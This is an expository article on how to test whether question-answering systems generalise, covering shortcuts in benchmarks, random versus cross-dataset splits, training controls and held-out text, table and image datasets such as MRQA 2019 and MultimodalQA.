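# Testing whether a question-answering system generalises: training on one benchmark and evaluating on held-out text, table and image datasets

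## What it means for a question-answering system to generalise

A question-answering system is a program that takes a question in ordinary language, usually with some material that contains the answer, and returns an answer. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are published sets of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule, usually split into training and test parts. A system generalises to the extent that what it learned from its training questions also helps it answer questions of another kind.

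A high benchmark score is weak evidence that a question-answering system generalises. The system may have learned patterns specific to that benchmark, such as its writers' phrasing and which answers recur, and little of the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. One check is to train the system on a single benchmark and then score it, with no further training, on datasets that other people built in other ways.

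### One question, three kinds of evidence

A question-answering system has to do different work to reach the same answer from a paragraph, a table or a photograph. Suppose the answer to "How many floors does the school have?" is three. Hannan, Jain and Bansal (2020) collected a very similar question for *ManyModalQA* from a worker who was looking at a Wikipedia page. If the evidence is a paragraph, the system might have to find the phrase "a three-storey brick building" and recognise that storeys are floors. If it is a table, the system has to find the row labelled "Floors" and read the value beside it. If it is a photograph, the word "three" may not appear at all, so the system has to identify the building and count its rows of windows.

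The modality of evidence is its form, such as running text, a table, an image, sound or video. A question's wording often reveals which modality its answer is in. Hannan and his co-authors trained a network to predict, from the question alone, whether the answer was in text, a table or an image. The network was right 92.65% of the time on questions pooled from existing datasets, and 77.49% of the time on their own test questions, whose writers were told to hide the modality. A question's wording can therefore also hint at which dataset it came from.

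### Training and the two kinds of score

A base model is the pretrained model before the training being studied. Developers train it further in one of two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given answers or worked solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Here, an answer is usually rewarded for matching a reference answer.

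The in-distribution score is the score on test questions that people collected in the same way as the training questions. Questions are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different source or a different process. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers, put this formally. Each dataset has a probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and correct outputs y, which factors as

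p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

A shift exists whenever this distribution differs between training and test. The inputs may change, as when the test questions are about different things. The right output for a given input may also change, as when one dataset's annotators answer "tennis" and another's answer "a tennis match". A dataset is therefore out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to another dataset. For a large pretrained model, that other dataset is usually just the fine-tuning data, since few outsiders know what the pretraining data contained.

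Researchers disagree about whether SFT or RL generalises better. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) tested both on a card-arithmetic game and a navigation task. The gains from RL carried over to new rules and visual conditions, while SFT struggled with both. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traced part of that failure to training instructions that never varied. If jack, queen and king count as ten in every training example, the model goes on counting them as ten even when the test instructions give them other values. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026) is a theoretical analysis of a simplified model in which each kind of question has K valid answers, standing for different solution methods. RL's error stays small under any new mix of methods. SFT's error stays small if the test relies on methods that each had a probability of at least 1/log K in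 the training data, but its accuracy is at most one half if those methods had a probability of 1/K or less. On this account, the coverage of the training data matters as much as the training method. The two experimental papers changed the rules within one task, which is a milder test than moving to another dataset.

### A new dataset, a new subject or a new modality

People use "generalisation" for very different kinds of change. The mildest is a new dataset on the same subject and in the same modality, such as a second set of questions about everyday photographs, collected by another team with different instructions and workers. Hupkes and colleagues class this as robustness, and note that shifts arising from data collection are generally unintended and can be hard to spot.

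A change of subject area, which researchers call a change of domain, is easier to see. For example, a system trained on encyclopaedia articles may be tested on biomedical abstracts, which use different vocabulary and require different background knowledge. The same review acknowledges that "domain" has no precise definition.

A system can fail on a subject it has already learned when that subject appears in a new modality. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), researchers joined a pretrained vision model to a pretrained language model through an adapter, a small component that passes image features to the language model. They trained the combination on paired images and texts that left out certain concepts. The combined models failed to detect the held-out concepts in every case, even though a vision model and a language model can each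 have learned a concept such as "zebra" separately.

A single test can change the dataset, the subject and the modality at once, as when a system trained on Wikipedia paragraphs is tested on photographed company accounts. If the score falls, the test doesn't show which change was responsible. Gains can be just as uneven. In *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on questions about how objects in photographs relate to one another. Its accuracy rose from 36.01% to 75.28% on another set of photograph questions, but only from 28.91% to 30.21% on a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. The researchers interpreted the results as a gain in general ability. However, the larger gain may simply reflect the model learning to answer in a suitable form, because a slightly smaller model from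 another family scored about 74% on what appears to be the same photograph set before any such training.

### Why a random test split is a weak test

*Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) describes shuffling a dataset and holding out a fixed fraction of it as still the default way to make a test set. This method detects a system that has only memorised individual questions, but it is poor at detecting a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer on a dataset without the skill the dataset is meant to test. Shuffling leaves every pattern about equally common in the training and test sets, so a crude rule that works on 40% of the training questions of some type will work on roughly 40% of the test questions of that type.

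In VQA, a widely used set of questions about photographs, a system can often guess the right answer from a question's opening words alone. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". People wrote the questions while looking at the picture and seldom asked about things that were not there, so answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a", without reading the rest or looking at the image, is correct 87% of the time. A random split leaves these patterns in both the training and test data, so a system that relies on them still scores well. When Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, divided the questions so that the common answers differed between training and test, every model they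 tried did much worse.

The training and test sets also share question writers. A few crowdworkers often write most of a dataset, and each has a style. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a language model of the time, on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions in which one person had written 24% of the examples. They tested it on questions by people who had written none of the training data. In all five such splits, accuracy was lower than on a random split of the same size, by up to 23 points. To check whether those people had just written harder questions, the team held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10 to 30% of that writer's questions into the training set, keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, on both OpenBookQA and a second set, CommonsenseQA.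 Difficulty alone would not explain that rise. On MNLI, a far larger set of sentence pairs, the change was marginal. The effect is real, but it depends on how few people wrote the data. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) repeated the separate-writer test on questions about television clips, and scores fell in nine of ten splits.

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset that uses templates to turn database entries into questions such as "Where was x educated at?". A random split of such data would put the same sentence in both the training and test sets, with a different name in it.

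Training and test sets can also share sources. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that splitting a collection sentence by sentence leaves parts of the same document in both sets. Whole questions can recur too. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) defines question overlap as a test question having a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set, and answer overlap as a test answer also occurring as a training answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives 32.5% question overlap and 63.6% answer overlap for Natural Questions, a benchmark built from Google searches.

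Gorman and Bedrick argued in 2019 that fixed standard splits give misleading rankings of systems and that researchers should re-split at random. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) replied that random splits consistently overestimate performance on new samples across a mixed set of language tasks. Deliberately harder splits of the same data help somewhat. When Larson and Shah split examples so that the training and test sets were unlike each other, accuracy on text classification fell by up to 36.1 points. But dissimilar test sets are not always harder. One of their splits separated short film-review sentences from long ones, and accuracy did not change even though a classifier could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly. The 2020 paper also found that even biased splits often overestimated real-world performance. Every split of a dataset shares that dataset's writers and sources,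 so avoiding this limitation requires testing on a dataset that somebody else collected.

### Torralba and Efros: training on one dataset, testing on others

The classic statement of this test comes from image recognition. Torralba and Efros (2011) began *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* by training a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve popular datasets to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, although most of the datasets were meant to sample the same visual world.

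Torralba and Efros then measured how well classifiers trained on one dataset worked on others. They took six datasets that all had cars and people labelled, trained a classifier on each, and tested it on all six. The score was average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks images containing the object above images without it. For cars, classifiers averaged 53.4% on their own dataset and 27.5% on the others. The classifier trained on Caltech-101, a set of tidy pictures of single objects, fell from 96.9% to 26.7%. Torralba and Efros named four likely causes: which images the collectors selected, how photographers framed the object, how annotators separated the categories, and which images each dataset included as examples of "not a car".

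They blamed the data as well as the algorithms. If a dataset's cars are all racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable program will learn from it that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car. A drop in performance on another dataset therefore depends on both the learner and the data it was trained on.

*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) reports that a modern network could identify which of three huge web collections an image came from with 84.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of this accuracy to traces of the images' original resolution, which remain after resizing. When they grouped images by content instead, the collections were nearly indistinguishable. Being able to tell two datasets apart therefore does not show that a system trained on one will fail on the other. Finding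 that out requires training the system on one dataset and testing it on the other.

### Reading a cross-dataset matrix

Chao, Hu and Sha (2018), in *Cross-Dataset Adaptation for Visual Question Answering*, brought the method to question answering. They used Visual7W and VQA, two sets of multiple-choice questions about photographs. Visual7W has almost no yes/no questions, so they removed those from VQA and called the remainder VQA⁻. Their system was a small neural network that scored each candidate answer and picked the highest. It is long out of date, and its accuracy figures, in per cent, are included here as history and as an example of how to read such results.

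| Trained on | Tested on Visual7W | Tested on VQA⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| Visual7W | 65.7 | 28.1 |
| VQA⁻ | 53.4 | 55.6 |

Each row is one trained system and each column is one test. The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the in-distribution scores, and the other two cells hold the out-of-distribution scores.

Comparing scores along a row of the table is misleading because the tests are not equally hard. The system trained on VQA⁻ scores 55.6 on VQA⁻ and 53.4 on Visual7W, which looks like almost perfect transfer. But Visual7W offers four options per question and VQA offers eighteen, so guessing yields 25% on Visual7W and about 6% on VQA. Comparing scores down a column keeps the test fixed. On Visual7W, the system trained on VQA⁻ scores 12.3 points lower than the one trained on Visual7W. On VQA⁻, the system trained on Visual7W scores 27.5 points lower than the one trained on VQA⁻. Torralba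 and Efros had a more extreme case, in which their "person" classifier trained on the PASCAL dataset did better on the other datasets (27.1%) than on PASCAL itself (20.7%), largely because two of the others were easy.

To investigate the shortfalls, Chao and colleagues played "Name That Dataset", testing how accurately each part of a question identified the dataset it came from. Guessing would give 50%. The image alone gave 52.3%, the question alone 76.3%, and the wrong options alone 95.8%. So they repeated the cross-dataset experiment on versions of both datasets in which the same automatic procedure had produced six wrong options for every question. The system trained on Visual7W now scored 52.0 on Visual7W and 45.6 on VQA⁻, and the one trained on VQA⁻ scored 53.7 on VQA⁻ and 46.1 on Visual7W. Compared with the system trained on the dataset being tested, the other system's shortfall shrank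 to 5.9 points on Visual7W and 8.1 on VQA⁻. Much of the original gap therefore had to do with how the two teams invented wrong answers, and rather little with understanding pictures.

The images in that study hardly changed between datasets, because all the datasets take them from the same collection, COCO, as Zhang, Maidment and colleagues (2021) point out in *Domain-robust VQA with diverse datasets and methods but no target labels*. The matrix measures generalisation to a new dataset, not to a new modality.

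Chao and colleagues also filled in a larger matrix of five datasets, all with the automatic wrong options. The system trained on COCO-QA, whose questions were generated automatically from image captions, transferred worst. It scored 75.8 on COCO-QA and between 29.1 and 35.1 on the other four. The system trained on Visual Genome transferred best. It scored 58.1 on Visual7W, higher than the 52.0 of the system trained on Visual7W itself. This can happen when the system trained on a different dataset has seen far more data. Chao and colleagues count 727,751 training questions in Visual Genome and 69,817 in Visual7W. So even a comparison down a column, where every system is tested on the same dataset, mixes the kind of training data with its amount unless the researcher holds the amount fixed.

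## Choosing the benchmark to train on

The first step is to write down the claim that the test should support, including the skill, the material from which the system will learn it, and the new material on which the skill should show. For example, the claim might be that a model that learns to combine two facts from Wikipedia paragraphs will also get better at combining two facts from news articles. From this, a researcher knows which source benchmark and held-out dataset to look for, and which result would count against the claim. The claim that training on a benchmark "makes the model better at answering questions" is too vague for any result to count against it.

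The claim should also specify what changes between training and testing. *MULTIQA* (Talmor and Berant, 2019) attributes poor generalisation between reading datasets to differences in the language of the documents, the language of the questions, and the kind of reasoning the questions require. Scores dropped further when datasets differed in more of these ways.

### Breadth is not transfer

A method can do well on two benchmarks without transferring anything from one to the other. *EDMA* (Mezzi, Massacci and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of prompting existing models to answer questions over text, tables and images. The model lists the conditions that the answer must meet, then sorts the available passages, table rows and pictures by whether they meet each condition. To measure how far each split narrows the search, the method calculates its logical entropy, 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share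 of items in group i. Singling out one item in ten gives 0.18, and an even split gives 0.50. The model then answers from the route with the lowest value.

Mezzi and colleagues ran this on six models, with no further training. They tested on MultiModalQA and added ManyModalQA, by Hannan and co-authors, to show "generalizability". Average exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference, was 80.1% on MultiModalQA and 83.0% on ManyModalQA. With a prompt that asked the model to plan first, it was 57.4% and 60.0%, respectively.

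These results show that the method works on more than one benchmark. They can't show transfer, because the models learned nothing from MultiModalQA that they could apply to ManyModalQA. Testing transfer requires training a model and comparing its scores on the held-out dataset before and after. The comparison with older, trained systems doesn't test transfer either. On ManyModalQA, the new method scored 88.0% and the earlier UniMMQA system scored 52.1%, but the new method ran on GPT-5.2 and UniMMQA on the far smaller T5-3B. Mezzi and colleagues note that the gap partly reflects the underlying models.

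### One source or several

Results are easier to attribute when the model is trained on a single benchmark. If a model trained only on SQuAD, a set of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, improves on a held-out dataset, researchers have one group of writers and one style of answer to examine. With five sources, finding out which ones helped takes five more training runs, each leaving one out. The argument for using several is that a shortcut that works on one dataset often fails on another, so learning it improves training performance less. A mixture is also more likely to contain examples that resemble the test data.

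Talmor and Berant put this to the test with ten reading datasets. Their models are long out of date, so the figures are history, but few later studies have been as careful about amounts. They took exactly 75,000 examples from each large dataset and trained a separate model on each. These are the exact-match scores, in per cent, of the models built on BERT:

| Trained on | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
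|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 78.0 | 31.8 | 8.4 | 37.8 | 11.8 |
| NewsQA | 60.4 | 46.0 | 10.1 | 37.6 | 8.0 |
| SearchQA | 23.3 | 12.7 | 52.2 | 53.2 | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA | 36.3 | 18.8 | 39.2 | 60.7 | 8.8 |
| HotpotQA | 54.5 | 25.6 | 19.6 | 37.3 | 24.2 |

A model trained on SearchQA transferred to TriviaQA with little loss (53.2 against 60.7). Both datasets pair trivia questions with snippets from web searches. Training on NewsQA transferred fairly well to SQuAD, since crowdworkers wrote the questions for both about a single document. Transfer also depended on direction. A model trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining paragraphs, kept about 70% of the attainable score on SQuAD, whereas a model trained on SQuAD kept just under half on HotpotQA. Averaged over all the datasets, the best model not trained on the target dataset scored 31.5% lower, in relative terms, than one trained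 on it.

TriviaQA allowed a cleaner comparison because its questions come with several sets of documents. On questions paired with Google snippets, a model trained on those snippets scored 60.7, while one trained on Wikipedia pages for the same questions scored 48.4. The change in training documents alone therefore lowered the score by about 12 points.

WikiHop, whose questions are bare pairs of an entity and a relation, was the hardest dataset to generalise to. Training on the best other dataset gave a score of 12.6, against 52.9 for training on WikiHop itself. After further training on at most 15,000 WikiHop examples, the score rose to 50.5, and Talmor and Berant concluded that the unfamiliar question form had been the obstacle. That may be right, but a model with no other question-answering training did at least as well after training on WikiHop's examples, so models may have learned the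 reasoning from them as well as the question form.

A mixture of 15,000 examples from each of five datasets, again 75,000 in all, scored on average 3.7% below the best single source. The best source varied with the target. It was a version of TriviaQA for four of the five small datasets not used for training, and HotpotQA for DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. A researcher who has to choose before seeing any test scores can't count on picking the best source, and the mixture scored only slightly lower. Enlarging the mixture from 37,000 to 375,000 examples had a much larger effect, raising scores on the small datasets by 26%.

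In *Choose Your QA Model Wisely*, Luo, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) trained nine readers on six datasets separately and then together. On six held-out datasets, joint training beat the best single source by roughly 2 to 4 points of F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, for eight of the readers and by 7 points for the other. This was a demanding comparison, because they picked the best of the six single-source models separately for each test. However, the joint training set held about 517,000 examples and the largest single dataset 117,000, so volume probably explains part of the gain.

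Recent work on search agents, which are language models that look up documents before answering, supports the same conclusion, though less firmly than its averages suggest. *R1-Searcher* (2025) used RL to train a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, on a similar dataset called 2Wiki, or on both. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. Averaged over three test sets, the model trained on both datasets scored 60.6%, against 54.6% for HotpotQA alone and 43.6% for 2Wiki alone. But two of the test sets were HotpotQA and 2Wiki. On Bamboogle, the only test set that none of the models trained on, the scores were 52.8%, 50.4% and 32.8%. Bamboogle has 125 questions, so the model trained on both datasets answered three more correctly than the HotpotQA model, which answered 22 more than the 2Wiki model.

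*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports a similar comparison for a three-billion-parameter model. Training on HotpotQA as well as Natural Questions, where most answers need only one fact, raised average accuracy from 30.3% to 31.2% with a standard RL method and from 33.2% to 36.0% with the paper's own method. The average covers seven datasets, again including HotpotQA.

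There is also evidence against mixing sources. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared sources of mathematics questions for training reasoning models. The top-ranked source alone gave an average score of 37.6 across code, mathematics and science tests, while sixteen sources gave 33.8. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports the same trend, with one or two sources giving the best results and each further source making them worse. This result isn't fully independent, because *Klear-Reasoner* used the OpenThoughts quality ranking. In both papers, each added source was also of lower quality, so the number of sources and their quality changed together. Most of the loss in *OpenThoughts* was in mathematics, the subject of the training questions. Between one source and sixteen, accuracy fell from 60.1 to 50.3 on mathematics tests but went from 41.9 to 43.1 on science tests. Code scores followed no clear trend, at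 12.1 with one source, 6.9 with two, 12.6 with eight and 11.2 with sixteen.

A mixture of good sources is the safer choice when the goal is to build the strongest system. To measure transfer, it is better to train on one source per run, repeat this with several sources as in the grid above, and add a run on a mixture of equal size. In practice, many researchers reuse the sources chosen for earlier work. *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code* (2026) trained its search agent on 87,925 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the same combination as an earlier system, so that their scores would be comparable. Nine-tenths of those questions need only a single fact, so a claim about multi-step reasoning would rest on the remaining 8,757.

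### Question variety, modality and the form of the answers

A narrow benchmark makes it easier to tell which skill the model could have learned, but varied questions make that skill more likely to carry over. 2Wiki shows the risk of a narrow benchmark. The model trained only on 2Wiki earned higher rewards during training than the model trained on HotpotQA but scored lower on 2Wiki's own test questions (47.5% against 54.3%), so rising rewards are a poor guide to the quality of a training benchmark. *R1-Searcher* suggests that the model may have overfitted because 2Wiki's questions are too alike.

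Training only on text has a practical advantage for this test, because every table or image dataset then counts as a new modality. If the training data includes images, an image dataset can only test transfer to new images and questions. Mixed training may still produce the better system. *HoneyBee* (Bansal, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) reports major improvements across its tests from adding text-only problems with worked solutions to a set of image questions. Any dataset used for training can also no longer serve as a held-out test. *TABLET* (2025), a large collection of table images, therefore keeps 86,135 of its examples out of training so that the datasets they came from can be used for evaluation.

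The training answers may be short, like "11", or may include the working. Short answers take little work to collect, and RL can reward them directly. Worked solutions show the model a method, but a stronger model usually writes them, in which case any gain is partly due to that model. Bansal and colleagues controlled for this by having the same model write the solutions for every source they compared. They also kept the training method fixed and used subsets of similar size. The choice of source still changed average accuracy by up to four points.

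Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*, give an example of a worked answer about a table from the TableLLM training set. The answer to a question about how many works a writer published gives the total, 11, and adds that one can find it by counting the entries in the "Name" column. Training on TableLLM raised accuracy on HiTab, a held-out dataset of tables with nested headings, for all three base models they tested: from 35.5% to 44.1%, from 27.3% to 35.5% and from 39.6% to 45.3%.

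It also lowered one model's score on TabFact, where the model has to decide whether a table supports or refutes a statement, from 62.3% to 11.9%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The scoring program accepted a response only if it contained the right verdict and not the wrong one, so a likely explanation is that the model had begun to answer in a form that the program rejected.

### When the base model looks like an effect of the data

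Deng and colleagues designed their study to separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the base model, which earlier work on tables had not done. TableLlama started from a version of Llama 2, TableLLM from CodeLlama, and Table-GPT from GPT-3.5. Because each of these well-known models also used its own training data, ranking the finished models can't show which data was better.

So they applied the same four training sets to three base models of about seven billion parameters, Mistral, OLMo and Phi, all of which had already had general instruction training. The sets were 107,000 examples from TableLlama's data, 80,500 from TableLLM, 20,000 from TableBench and 66,000 from Table-GPT. They tested every combination, and the three untuned models, on sixteen table datasets. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on InfoTabs, another dataset of statements to check against tables,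 which none of the four training sets included:

| Training set | Mistral | OLMo | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 21.4 | 62.3 |
| TableLlama | 27.7 | 15.0 | 54.3 |
| TableLLM | 15.4 | 16.9 | 44.6 |
| TableBench | 27.5 | 6.5 | 65.3 |
| Table-GPT | 35.8 | 33.0 | 67.0 |

The original Mistral model scored higher on InfoTabs than any of the versions given further training. Excluding models trained on the dataset being tested, it also scored highest on four more datasets: TabFact, FeTaQA (questions with full-sentence answers), Beer (deciding whether two entries describe the same beer) and a test of spotting missing values. Among the trained versions, the one trained on Table-GPT's data scored highest on InfoTabs, but it was seven points below the original model, a drop that a comparison of only the trained versions would miss.

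The effect of the training data also depended on the model. Table-GPT's examples lowered Mistral's score but raised OLMo's by 11.6 points and Phi's by 4.7. TableBench's examples lowered Mistral's and OLMo's scores by about 15 points each and raised Phi's by three. Before tuning, the models' scores spanned 41 points, more than training on any dataset changed any model's score.

Results on WikiTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, show how a model's score after training can be confused with its gain from training. After training on TableLLM's data, OLMo scored 26.7%, Mistral 32.3% and Phi 37.7%. Phi finished 11 points ahead of OLMo, but it had started 10.3 points ahead. Phi gained 8.0 points and OLMo gained 7.3. TableLLM's data includes a version of WikiTQ, so these are not held-out scores, but held-out scores also depend on where each model started.

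TabFact and InfoTabs both test whether a model can check statements against tables from Wikipedia. Training Mistral on TableLlama's data, which includes TabFact, raised its score on TabFact from 62.3% to 86.8% but lowered its score on InfoTabs from 42.8% to 27.7%. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model learned patterns specific to one dataset instead of the reasoning. The TabFact result alone would have seemed good evidence that training on TabFact teaches a model to check statements against tables.

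### Controls to fix before training

The untuned base model has to take every test that the trained model takes, and the program that extracts their answers must recognise both models' answers equally well. Models trained by RL on mathematics learn to put the final answer in a marked box, which is where many scoring programs look first. Their base models often state the same answer in an ordinary sentence, which such programs miss. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) re-scored the stored outputs of four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, with a program that accepts both formats. The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from the change in format. When language models judged the same responses, the share was 77%. In a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain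 came from format, so researchers can't subtract a standard correction.

A second control is a copy of the base model trained on something unrelated. Part of what a model learns in training is to do what the prompt asks, and almost any training data might teach it that. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) compared Tabula-8B, a Llama model trained on a huge collection of tables, with Alpaca, the same Llama model trained on general instructions and no tables. Across 119 classification datasets, training on general instructions accounted for two-thirds of Tabula-8B's improvement over the untuned model, which would otherwise have been attributed to skill with tables.

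The amount of training data should be the same for every source, because its effect on scores is hard to predict. More data raised Talmor and Berant's scores, but it doesn't always help. When Deng and colleagues trained Mistral on 13,000 and then on 66,000 of Table-GPT's examples, most scores barely differed, and on the missing-values test the smaller set did better (29.4 against 23.8, with the untuned model at 30.2). *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a study of search agents, uses one codebase and one training set of 9,000 questions from three sources, and varies one factor at a time.

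Finally, the experiment needs several base models, preferably from different families, because some models improve even when the rewards are meaningless. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that rewarding a Qwen mathematics model at random raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), rewarding wrong answers greatly improved Qwen3-8B but not the Llama and OLMo models. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one possible explanation is that the Qwen models had already seen the test questions. A study that used only Qwen could therefore credit its training data with a gain that random rewards would mostly have produced.

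A record of the experiment should name the exact checkpoint (saved version of the model) from which training began, because the model's name alone may not be specific enough. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of its main pretraining on 3,896 billion tokens (word fragments) and one from 5 billion tokens later. Given identical practice answers and identical random rewards, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. With a different batch of practice answers, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9.

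## Choosing held-out datasets across text, tables and images

The choice of held-out datasets limits what a transfer test can show. If a model trained on HotpotQA improves on three other sets of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the result is no evidence that it will improve on tables, photographs or company accounts. A researcher choosing datasets needs to know where each one's evidence and questions came from, because datasets with different names often take both from the same sources.

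### The three tiers of MRQA 2019

For text, the MRQA 2019 shared task is still a good example to follow. In this competition, ten teams trained systems on the same questions, and the organisers, Fisch and colleagues, scored the systems on other datasets.

The organisers first converted 18 datasets to one format, in which each example had a question and a passage containing the answer word for word. They joined multiple documents into one passage and cut it off after 800 tokens. With a shared format, a system couldn't fail on a new dataset just because it had never learned to answer multiple-choice questions. But the conversion also removed the DROP questions whose answers have to be calculated, and the irrelevant paragraphs that normally surround the two useful ones in HotpotQA, so scores on these versions aren't comparable with scores on the originals.

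The teams trained their systems on six of the datasets: SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The rules barred training on any other question-answering data, so no team could win by collecting more questions. For another six datasets, the teams received development questions, which they could use to check a system but not to train it. These datasets covered material such as biomedical abstracts (BioASQ), film plots (DuoRC) and school science textbooks (TextbookQA), so a team could notice early if its system worked only on the training six. But a team that repeatedly checks its system against the same dataset also ends up tuning to it. The last six datasets guarded against this because the teams did not know which ones they were. They included children's stories and lecture transcripts.

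Fisch and colleagues then re-divided the second and third groups to get about 1,500 test questions per dataset, although three of the hidden datasets were smaller. They split the data so that no passage appeared in both the development part and the test part, which prevented teams from tuning their systems on passages used in the test. They filled each test part from the dataset's original test questions first, which kept those questions out of the data that teams could see.

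The best system, D-Net from Baidu, averaged 72.5 F1 on the 12 held-out datasets, 10.7 points above a baseline built on BERT. Its lead was 11.5 points on the six datasets with development questions and 10.0 on the hidden six, so tuning to the visible datasets probably explains little of the lead. The raw scores are less informative because the hidden datasets were easier. D-Net scored 76.1 on them and 68.9 on the others, while the baseline scored 66.1 and 57.4.

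These results are now dated, and even when new, they were more informative about base models than about training for transfer. The top three systems all used XLNet, a newer pretrained model than BERT, and Fisch and colleagues attribute a significant gain to that change alone. They also trained the BERT baseline further on the development questions of each visible dataset. It gained 4.6 points on average but caught up with D-Net on only one of the six datasets, a set of template questions about a small number of relations.

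A research team can copy this design by asking a colleague to choose the last group of datasets and keep the choice secret. The team then can't tune its system to those datasets, though the base model's pretraining data may still include any that are public.

### Datasets in common use

The table lists datasets that researchers often use for such tests. The sizes are total question counts, including training questions, and some are rounded.

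| Modality | Dataset | Source of the evidence | Who wrote the questions | Answer form | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | HotpotQA | Pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs | Crowdworkers | Short text, yes or no | 112,000 |
| Text | Natural Questions | Wikipedia pages | Users of Google search | Short text or a passage | 300,000 |
| Table | WikiTableQuestions | Wikipedia tables | Crowdworkers | Short text, number or list | 22,000 |
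| Table | HiTab | Statistical reports and Wikipedia | Annotators, from sentences in the sources | Cell value or calculated number | 10,700 |
| Table and text | TAT-QA | Company financial reports | Annotators with financial training | Text, count or calculated number | 16,552 |
| Table and text | FinQA | Company financial reports | Finance professionals | Mostly calculated numbers | 8,281 |
| Image | VQAv2 | COCO photographs | Crowdworkers | Mostly one word | 1.1 million |
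| Image | GQA | Visual Genome photographs | A program | One word or a short phrase | 22 million |
| Image | VizWiz | Photographs taken by blind people | The same people | Short phrase or "unanswerable" | Over 31,000 |
| Text, table and image | MultimodalQA | Wikipedia | A program, with crowdworkers rephrasing | Short text, sometimes a list | 29,918 |
| Text, table and image | ManyModalQA | Wikipedia | Crowdworkers | One word | 10,190 |
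| Text and image | WebQA | Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons | Crowdworkers | Full sentence | Over 40,000 |
| Text and table | HybridQA | Wikipedia tables and linked passages | Crowdworkers | Short text | 70,000 |

The test sets are much smaller. In *General Table Question Answering via Answer-Formula Joint Generation*, Wang, Zhang and Nie (2025) tested on 4,344 questions from WikiTableQuestions, 1,584 from HiTab and 1,147 from FinQA.

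Every dataset here except TAT-QA, FinQA and VizWiz draws on Wikipedia, Wikimedia Commons, COCO or Visual Genome, whose photographs overlap with COCO's. Training on HotpotQA and testing on WikiTableQuestions and MultimodalQA covers text, tables and images, but all three datasets are built from Wikipedia. The topics, the names and the way articles describe them stay much the same, so good results may not carry over to a hospital's records or a company's accounts.

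Newer datasets can still have this problem. *CROSSMODALQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,863 questions that each require both text and images, with an average of 3.5 reasoning steps. A language model wrote the questions from a graph of linked facts, which is a new method, but the articles again come from Wikipedia and the images from Wikimedia Commons.

*VT-Bench* (Jia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) still uses MultimodalQA but adds a new dataset, DVM-Car QA, which pairs a photograph of a car with a table of 10, 20 or 50 vehicles. Exactly one row matches the car in the photograph, for example by its colour. The model needs both the photograph and the table, because it has to find that row and then read a value from it, count the vehicles that meet some condition relative to it, or calculate an average.

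### How MultimodalQA combines text, tables and images

Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2021) built the complicated questions in *MULTIMODALQA* from simple ones. They started with Wikipedia tables that had 10 to 25 rows and at least three associated images. They linked each table to photographs or posters of the people, places and films it mentions, and to paragraphs from existing reading-comprehension datasets that mention the same things.

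The next step was to gather questions that need only one kind of evidence. A program generated the table questions from a template. Crowdworkers wrote the image questions, some about a single picture and others about a set of pictures, such as all the posters in an actor's filmography. The text questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

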